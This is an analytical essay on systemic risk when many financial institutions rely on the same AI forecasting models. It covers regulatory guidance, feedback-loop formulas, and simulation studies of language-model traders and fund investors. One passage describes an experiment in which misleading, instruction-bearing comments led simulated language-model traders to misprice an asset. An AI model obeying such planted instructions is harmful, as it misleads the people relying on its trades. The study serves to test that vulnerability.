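Current American guidance on model risk requires none of this. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced guidance from 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* recommends that banks compare a model's results with actual outcomes, keep monitoring it after introduction and examine vendors' models as well as their own. It describes these as sound practices,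 not enforceable standards. A bank won't face criticism just for ignoring them, but supervisors can act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

The guidance also excludes generative AI because the agencies consider the technology new and quickly changing. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) repeats this exclusion. The guidance therefore covers a bank's value-at-risk formula but not a probability from a language model. The agencies let each bank decide what controls such tools need, and in April they announced that they would ask for information on banks' use of AI.

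The agencies advise banks to consider the combined risk from models that rely on the same assumptions, data or methods, because one problem could affect several of them at once. This advice covers only the models within one bank, so a bank could follow it fully and never discover that its competitors use the same language model.

CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reported in June 2026, citing unnamed sources, that US bank examiners had begun to ask about AI in routine inspections, including how banks oversee their vendors. On 4 November the OCC issued a framework for its examiners, *Super Intelligence* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that the agency now uses "super intelligence" for what it used to call artificial intelligence.

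The OCC's framework covers several of these problems. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) reports that the OCC recognises that validating a system once may not be enough if its answers vary or a vendor can change it. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) adds that examiners may consider whether a bank can explain or trace what a system produces, and how much the bank depends on other companies' models. The National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* notes that examiners may also look at whether a bank's records are good enough to reconstruct a system's important actions.

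According to all four law-firm summaries, the framework creates no new requirements for banks. Some banks may still end up with usable logs, because records that let a bank reconstruct an AI agent's payment would also help it trace a bad forecast. An examiner who visits several banks could then compare their logs, but would have to choose to, because the framework is a guide to examining one bank at a time.

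## From similar forecasts to simultaneous action

Pooled logs can show that banks made the same error, but the damage depends on what the banks did with the forecast. In the earlier example, a shared error lowered the estimated chance of a funding freeze from 30% to 22%, and every bank set aside extra cash if the estimate reached 25%. If the banks' thresholds were instead spread evenly from 10% to 50%, and there were no run-to-run noise, the error would change the decision only at banks with thresholds between 22% and 30%, which is one bank in five.

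Different decision rules can keep institutions that share a forecast from acting simultaneously. A common rule, such as a limit that a supervisor sets for everyone, removes that protection. The risk also depends on how quickly institutions have to act, whether they can reverse the decision, and above all whether their actions change the event they are forecasting.

### How a forecast changes its own outcome

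Suppose a wrong forecast leads banks to sell a bond, and its price falls by 1%. The lower price prompts more selling, which takes off a further r percent, and that fall causes another of r² percent. If r is between −1 and 1, the total fall in percent is

**1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 / (1 − r)**

With r at 0.3, the price falls by 1.43% in total, and with r at 0.8 it falls by 5%. If r is 1 or more, the fall continues until something outside the loop stops it, such as new buyers or a trading halt. The hedge fund losses of August 2007 seem to have come from a loop of this kind. In weather forecasting r is zero, because the forecast doesn't affect the storm.

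*Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (Meng and Chen, 2026), which shares its main title with the European Systemic Risk Board's report, estimates that r is between 0.15 and 0.35 for AI-driven investing. That would make extreme losses 18–54% larger. The estimate is rough. Meng and Chen infer the share of institutions using AI, about 70%, from how similar investment funds' portfolios have become, which partly assumes that AI caused the similarity. They also lack a direct measure of how strongly mispricing affects companies' real value, so they infer it from how slowly gaps between price and value close.

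Many forecasts used in policy, supply and insurance fall between the bond and storm cases, and r can be negative. Suppose many institutions wrongly forecast a grain shortage. If farmers believe the forecast and plant more, the price rises less than it otherwise would. With r at −0.5, the final effect is two thirds of the initial effect. But if importers believe the forecast, they buy early and help create the shortage. Importers can act within days, while farmers have to wait for the next harvest, so the loop may enlarge the error before correcting it.

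In insurance, whether acting on a shared forecast can make it come true depends on what is being forecast. If every insurer overestimates the flood risk in one valley and stops selling cover there, the river is no more likely to flood. But house prices may fall because buyers can't insure the houses, which would make a forecast of falling prices come true. If every insurer underestimates the risk, nothing unusual happens until the flood, when they all have to pay claims that their premiums don't cover.

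Policy can make it impossible to tell whether a forecast was wrong. A central bank that forecasts 4% inflation may raise interest rates, and inflation may then come in at 2%. The forecast might have been right and the higher rates effective, or the forecast might have been wrong and the higher rates unnecessary. If other central banks used the same model and reacted the same way, none of them would have a comparison to show which explanation was correct.

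### Forecasts that return as evidence

Retrieval adds another feedback loop, because when an institution publishes a forecast or trades on it, other institutions' language models can find the published text or the changed price and use it as evidence.

The effect on prices is easy to calculate. Suppose all institutions use the same model, and its own analysis has an error of e. They give a weight of w to a market price and 1 − w to that analysis. They also make up a share k of the market, and the remaining traders are right on average, so the price's error is k times the error of the institutions' final forecast. That final error is then

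**F = (1 − w)e / (1 − wk)**

Suppose the institutions start with an error of 10 percentage points and give the market price a weight of one half when they revise their forecasts. If they have no influence on the price, looking at it reduces their error to 5 points. The error is 6.7 points if they account for half the market and 9.1 points if they account for nine tenths. In the last case, the price itself is off by 8.2 points, so an analyst who compares the model's answer with the market will see two figures that nearly agree and may mistake this for independent confirmation.

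In this calculation, the loop never makes the error larger than it was at the start. It only removes the correction that an independent price would have provided. Published text can make the error larger. For example, a bank's model may treat recession warnings from three institutions as independent and raise its forecast each time, although the same language model may have produced all three from the same statistics.

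Weather centres also reuse their own forecasts, but they correct them with new measurements. A recession forecaster has no measurements of next year's economy, so an error in circulation can go uncorrected until the official figures appear.

A slower version of the loop runs through training. Meng and Chen describe systems that developers retrain on market data, including price movements that the systems' own predictions caused. If most institutions forecast a fall and sell, the price falls and the forecast looks accurate. Meng and Chen call this a "competence illusion". A bank that scores its forecaster on short-term prices could see the score improve as the feedback gets stronger.

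The retrieval loop is still an inference from how its parts work. The tests with false articles showed that forecasters act on reports they retrieve, and the Bridgewater tests showed that market prices improve their forecasts. But these tests used fixed archives or questions that the forecasters did not noticeably influence, so the researchers could not observe a complete loop.

### Traders who all read the same commentary

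The experiments by Ross and colleagues come closer, because their simulated traders do move the price. Before building a market, the researchers ran the 64-scenario test, which varied the price gap, the recent price trend, the volatility and the analysts' views. Once the response to the price gap was removed, the results implied a correlation of roughly one half between the seven models' trades.

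The correlation was higher between more capable models. Ross and colleagues measured capability with general tests unrelated to trading. Capability and whether the two models came from the same company together accounted for 47% or 58% of the variation between pairs, depending on the test. Sharing a company made no statistically significant difference. Ross and colleagues conclude that buying models from more companies does not address the main cause of similar behaviour, which fits the pattern Kim and colleagues found in multiple-choice answers.

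The result on companies rests on very few cases. The paper's appendix lists eight models, two from each of four companies, but the experiment used only seven. Whichever model was left out, only three of the 21 pairs can have come from the same company. The pairs also overlap, since each model appears in six of them, so the data are less informative than the test assumes. A weak model may simply trade more erratically. If the average of its five answers is still noisy, it will correlate poorly with every other model, even if its underlying tendencies are the same. Most of the models were small and cheap, and the list includes none of the strongest models of 2026.

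For the market itself, Ross and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of trading in a single asset. Its true value was 100 at first, jumped to 120 in round 33 and fell to 90 in round 66. Language-model traders saw the price, its recent history, their own cash and holdings, and an approximate fair value. The other traders bought and sold at random. After each round, the price moved according to

**new price = old price + δ × (units bought − units sold) / number of traders**

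Here δ says how strongly orders move the price. Each market contained only one company's model, and they ran each version five times.

As language models replaced more of the random traders, the price stayed closer to the true value. All three models tested had this effect. When each model traded alone, the average gap between price and value was about 1.3 with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.7 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.1 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet, the most capable of the three, left the largest gap because it placed the smallest orders for a given mispricing. Similar behaviour helped here because all the traders bought when the price was too low, which made it rise faster.

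Every trader then received eight comments in every round. In one version, the comments were general and pointed in different directions, and the models still traded well. In the other, all eight claimed the displayed fair value was 25–30% too high and told the traders to use a lower figure. When the true value jumped to 120 and the price was still near 100, a trader who followed this advice would have calculated a value of about 92 to 96 and sold.

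With language models as the only traders, the average gap between price and value rose to five to seven times its level in a market of random traders. Every order had moved the price towards the true value when the comments were neutral, but with misleading comments only 68% of Gemini's orders did, 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's. Adding more traders increased the error because they all had the same wrong information.

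This is good evidence that agreement can either correct a price or distort it, depending on the information, but the size of the effect is weak evidence about real markets. The comments included an instruction, so the experiment partly measured obedience, and no trader had a source that contradicted the comments. Ross and colleagues ran each version only three times and did not test people who had read the same comments. The asset's true value also followed a fixed schedule, so a wrong price could not damage the company behind it.

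Traders can behave alike because they use the same model or because something in the market affects all of them. According to the paper's appendix, the main common influence in the simulation was that all traders started with the same cash and holdings, so they reached their limits at similar moments. Mixing models from different companies would not remove that influence. Banks with similar balance sheets and the same capital rules could likewise act together even if their forecasters had nothing in common.

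### Investors who may leave a fund

*Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, seems to point the other way. Its language-model investors often failed to act alike, although they all used the same model and prompt.

In the experiment, 50 investors own shares in a fund, and 30 of them decide whether to leave now or stay. Leaving pays 1. The fund has to sell assets at a discount to pay those who leave, which reduces what remains for the others:

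**payoff from staying = 2θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W)**

W is the number of investors who leave, and θ, which ranged from 0.4 to 1, is the strength of the fund's investments. If θ is 0.6 and nobody leaves, staying pays 1.2. If 20 investors leave, it pays exactly 1, and if all 29 others leave, it pays 0.79. Leaving is always better when θ is below 0.5, and staying is always better when θ is 0.77 or more. In between, the best choice depends on what the others do.

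Anand and colleagues compared DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model from 2025, with Q-learning programs that had practised the game 500,000 times. Both kinds of investor chose correctly when one option was always better. In the middle range, the Q-learners all left when θ was below about 0.56 and all stayed when it was higher, while the language-model investors split between leaving and staying. Anand and colleagues used another language model to sort the written reasoning and found that some investors expected everyone to choose the outcome best for the group. Others expected caution, assumed even odds or prepared for the worst. The written reasoning may not describe the real cause of a choice, but the decisions clearly show the split.

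So in the basic game, some language-model investors left in situations where every Q-learner stayed. The claim that language models run less readily than Q-learners comes from two other versions of the game. In one, θ became the probability that the fund paid anything. The average payoff was unchanged, and the language models behaved almost exactly as before, but the Q-learners left at values of θ up to about 0.85. They lowered their estimate of the value of staying each time a fund failed, and because they experimented less over time, they seldom corrected estimates that had fallen too low.

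In the other version, each investor received a private estimate of θ that could be off by up to 0.05. The language models now all reasoned that they should leave if their estimate was below a certain cutoff. When the true θ was 0.55, 16 left and 14 stayed, only because their estimates differed. This fits the earlier evidence on private data, since investors who reasoned the same way acted differently when they had different information. The Q-learners left more often than the theory predicts. Fewer of the language models left when Anand and colleagues removed every reference to funds and investing from the prompt.

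Much of the conflict with Ross and colleagues arises because the two teams measured different things. Ross and colleagues averaged five answers from each model before comparing models, which removed most of the run-to-run noise. Anand and colleagues counted 30 single answers from one model. They had set the temperature to zero, so they attribute the split in answers to the tiny numerical differences that remain between runs. Institutions that followed the majority answer from several runs would lose most of this variety, as the banks in the threshold example did by averaging.

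The tasks also differed. Ross and colleagues showed their traders roughly what the asset was worth, so there was a correct trade, and the misleading comments gave all the traders the same reason to make the wrong one. In the middle range of the fund game, the correct choice depends on what the others will do, and the prompt included no information about that. A news report that other investors were leaving could create a common expectation, but Anand and colleagues did not test one.

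Neither team compared language models with people. Ross and colleagues compared them with random traders, and Anand and colleagues compared them with Q-learners, so "stabilising" and "less prone to run" have different meanings in the two papers. Their results are compatible, because language models may act alike when the evidence favours one action and unpredictably when the outcome depends on what the other models guess. A bank run could involve both behaviours if the models first disagree about a weak bank and then all retrieve the same alarming article.

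### Shared opinions and shared selling rules

Both experiments combine what an investor believes with how it acts on that belief. Saurabh Kohli's *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* separates the two in a simulated market of 20 shares, with price histories drawn from 1990 to 2022. Kohli imagines many clients whose AI advisers form opinions about shares, check the risk every day and trade automatically.

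The advisers' opinions are so similar that, however many clients there are, they contribute only as much variety as a small number of independent investors:

**effective number = 1 / [(1 − h)(c + (1 − c)H)]**

Here h is the fraction of an opinion's variance that reflects the individual client, which Kohli sets at 0.4, and c is the fraction of the remaining variance that all companies' models have in common, set at 0.48. H is again the sum of the squared market shares, here 0.66. The formula gives about 2.0 independent investors. Even if no two clients used the same provider, it would give only 3.5.

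Yet in the simulation these shared opinions mostly moved money from one share to another, while the worst market-wide falls came from automatic rules for reducing risk. Suppose an adviser normally keeps 60% of a portfolio in shares and aims for a volatility of 12%. If measured volatility rises to 24%, its rule halves the shareholding. All the advisers measure the same market, so they sell on the same days, whatever their models forecast. Kohli points out that investors had such formulas in October 1987, when portfolio insurance, a method of selling shares as prices fall, covered $60–90 billion of American equities.

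Spreading clients over more providers changed the size of the worst five-day falls by only 0.2%. Combining varied risk limits, slower trading and an automatic brake on the advisers' orders made those falls 63% smaller. Like the spread of thresholds among the banks, this result suggests that institutions can gain a lot from varying their rules even if they keep the same forecaster.

The simulation does not show that sharing a model is harmless. When one provider was compromised, the damage was about 5.7 times as large as in a market with many small providers. The simulated opinions are also random numbers with chosen correlations, not language model output. Kohli kept their influence small, so they normally shifted a portfolio only slightly from its standard mix. A shared forecast that persuaded every client to leave the stock market would probably have much larger effects.

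### When a more accurate algorithm makes everyone worse off

All these failures start with a false report, a shock or a burst of selling. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove that sharing an algorithm can do harm without any such trigger, even if the algorithm is more accurate than the people it replaces.

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same group of applicants. Each firm can have its own staff rank the applicants or buy a ranking from a vendor, who sells the same ranking to both. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked person on its list who is still available. If both use the vendor's list, the firm that chooses second gets the second person on it. If that firm had used its own staff, it would have had an independent ranking of the remaining applicants.

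An example shows how this can outweigh better accuracy. Suppose three applicants are worth 2, 1 and 0 to either firm. The firms' own staff rank the best applicant first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 59% of the time. Under the Mallows model, a standard description of imperfect rankings that Kleinberg and Raghavan also use, the average value of a firm's new employee is as follows:

| The firm uses | Other firm uses its own staff | Other firm uses the algorithm |
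|---|---|---|
| Its own staff | 1.241 | 1.230 |
| The algorithm | 1.272 | 1.233 |

Each firm hires a better employee on average by using the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But when both use it, each firm's hire averages 1.233, compared with 1.241 if both had relied on their own staff. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that such a case exists for any level of human accuracy if two conditions hold. First, when two independent rankings disagree about the best applicant, the applicant ranked first on either list must be better on average than the one ranked second on that list. Second, the firm that chooses later must be better off when the earlier firm's ranking is less accurate.

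The loss in the example is less than 1%, and a much more accurate algorithm would eliminate it. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that the general danger is smaller than critics suppose. Raghavan co-wrote both papers. He and Hedden object that the model assumes independent human errors, although hiring managers share biases, such as favouring attractive applicants. They also note that firms can stop using a common algorithm when independent information is worth more. They cite a result that firms choosing freely achieve at least half the best possible total, and usually come much closer to it.

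Their third reply is that a shared algorithm can combine the separate ones. They simulated firms hiring from 1,000 applicants with three systems: one common estimate of each applicant, a separate estimate for each firm, and the average of those separate estimates. Firms that shared the average hired the best people, closely followed by firms with separate estimates. But someone has to collect the separate information before averaging it, and Hedden and Raghavan doubt whether this is practical.

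Kleinberg and Raghavan's result does not carry over directly to forecasting, because a hundred banks can all use the same correct forecast of 30%, whereas only one firm can hire the best applicant. The same problem arises, though, when institutions act on a shared forecast by competing for something scarce. If two food importers rely on the same forecast of which country will have grain to spare, both will approach the same exporters, and the second may have to accept a worse deal. With separate forecasts, one of them might have found a better supplier elsewhere.

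The reply about combining algorithms only partly carries over. Institutions that all use the same average still make its remaining error at the same time, as they would with a recommended mixture of models. Hiring the best people on average is a suitable goal for a labour market, but a banking system also has to avoid the occasional day when nearly every bank is wrong.

Hedden and Raghavan think the best objection to a shared algorithm is that it may stop people from discovering better options. In another simulation, people took turns choosing between two options of unknown quality, and each picked the one with the better average result so far. A few bad early results could lead everyone who saw them to avoid the better option permanently. Groups that kept separate records were less likely to overlook it, because bad luck in one group did not affect the others. Hedden and Raghavan prove that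 this holds generally if the simulation runs long enough. They add that a little deliberate experimentation, or some people with unusual preferences, can solve the problem.

Acting on similar forecasts can hide a shared error only when the decision determines whether anyone observes the outcome. Everyone learns who won an election, whatever they forecast, but a bank that refuses a loan never finds out whether the borrower would have repaid it. If every bank's model overestimates the risk of lending to a certain kind of company, no bank will make the loans that would expose the mistake. One lender with a different forecast could make those loans and provide the missing evidence for the others. Similarly, insurers that all refuse to cover a new technology don't learn what the claims would have been.

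### Losing the human alternative

Institutions can abandon a bad common algorithm only if they still have something else to use. If a bank stops making its own forecasts, its analysts may lose the skill to make them, and the bank may then keep using the shared model even after it becomes unreliable.

Meng and Chen turn this argument into an equation. If V is the variance of the errors in human judgement, then in each period

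**next V = V × (1 + κd)**

Here d is the institution's reliance on AI, from 0 to 1, and κ is the rate at which people lose skill. With full reliance and κ at 5% a quarter (an illustrative figure), the variance doubles in about three and a half years, and the typical error grows by 41%. Suppose a bank's analysts were typically off by 10 percentage points when it replaced them with a model that was off by 9. Three and a half years later, after a change in the economy, the model is off by 12. The original analysts would have done better, but the bank's current analysts are off by 14, so it keeps the model.

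Meng and Chen prove that in their model, the conditions for returning to human judgement become harder to meet the longer institutions rely on AI. They also prove that this effect disappears if people's skills don't decline. The result therefore depends on assuming that skills decline, and the proof is not evidence that banks face this difficulty. Meng and Chen support the assumption with research on forgetting and on airline pilots who lost skills through automation. The pilots' experience makes the assumption plausible, but it doesn't show how quickly people who forecast defaults or inflation would lose their skills.

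Their own data do not measure skill either. They used 99.5 million records of American fund holdings and found that an index of portfolio similarity rose from 0.089 in the earlier period to 0.100 in the later one. The later period begins in late 2016, long before institutions could have used current language models. Funds can also become more alike for other reasons, such as the growth of a few very large companies.

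The equation probably exaggerates the loss, because it lets human errors grow without limit. Meng and Chen derive it from a fuller version, in which people forget a fixed share of what they know and learn from the cases they still work on:

**next precision = (1 − f) × precision + (1 − d) × new information**

Precision is 1 divided by V, and f is the share people forget in each period. Under this version, analysts who keep making a fifth of the forecasts themselves eventually have a fifth of their former precision. Their typical error is then about 2.2 times as large as with full practice, but it stops growing. If they return to full practice, they regain precision at the same rate they lost it. By this equation, going back would be possible, but slow and difficult.

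A bank could help its analysts keep their forecasting skill by having them write down their own forecasts for some questions before they see the model's. The results would also show whether their skill was declining. Other banks would share some of the benefit, because they could hire these analysts if the common model failed. But if it failed for every bank in the same week, they would all need experienced forecasters at the same time, and each forecaster can work for only one bank.
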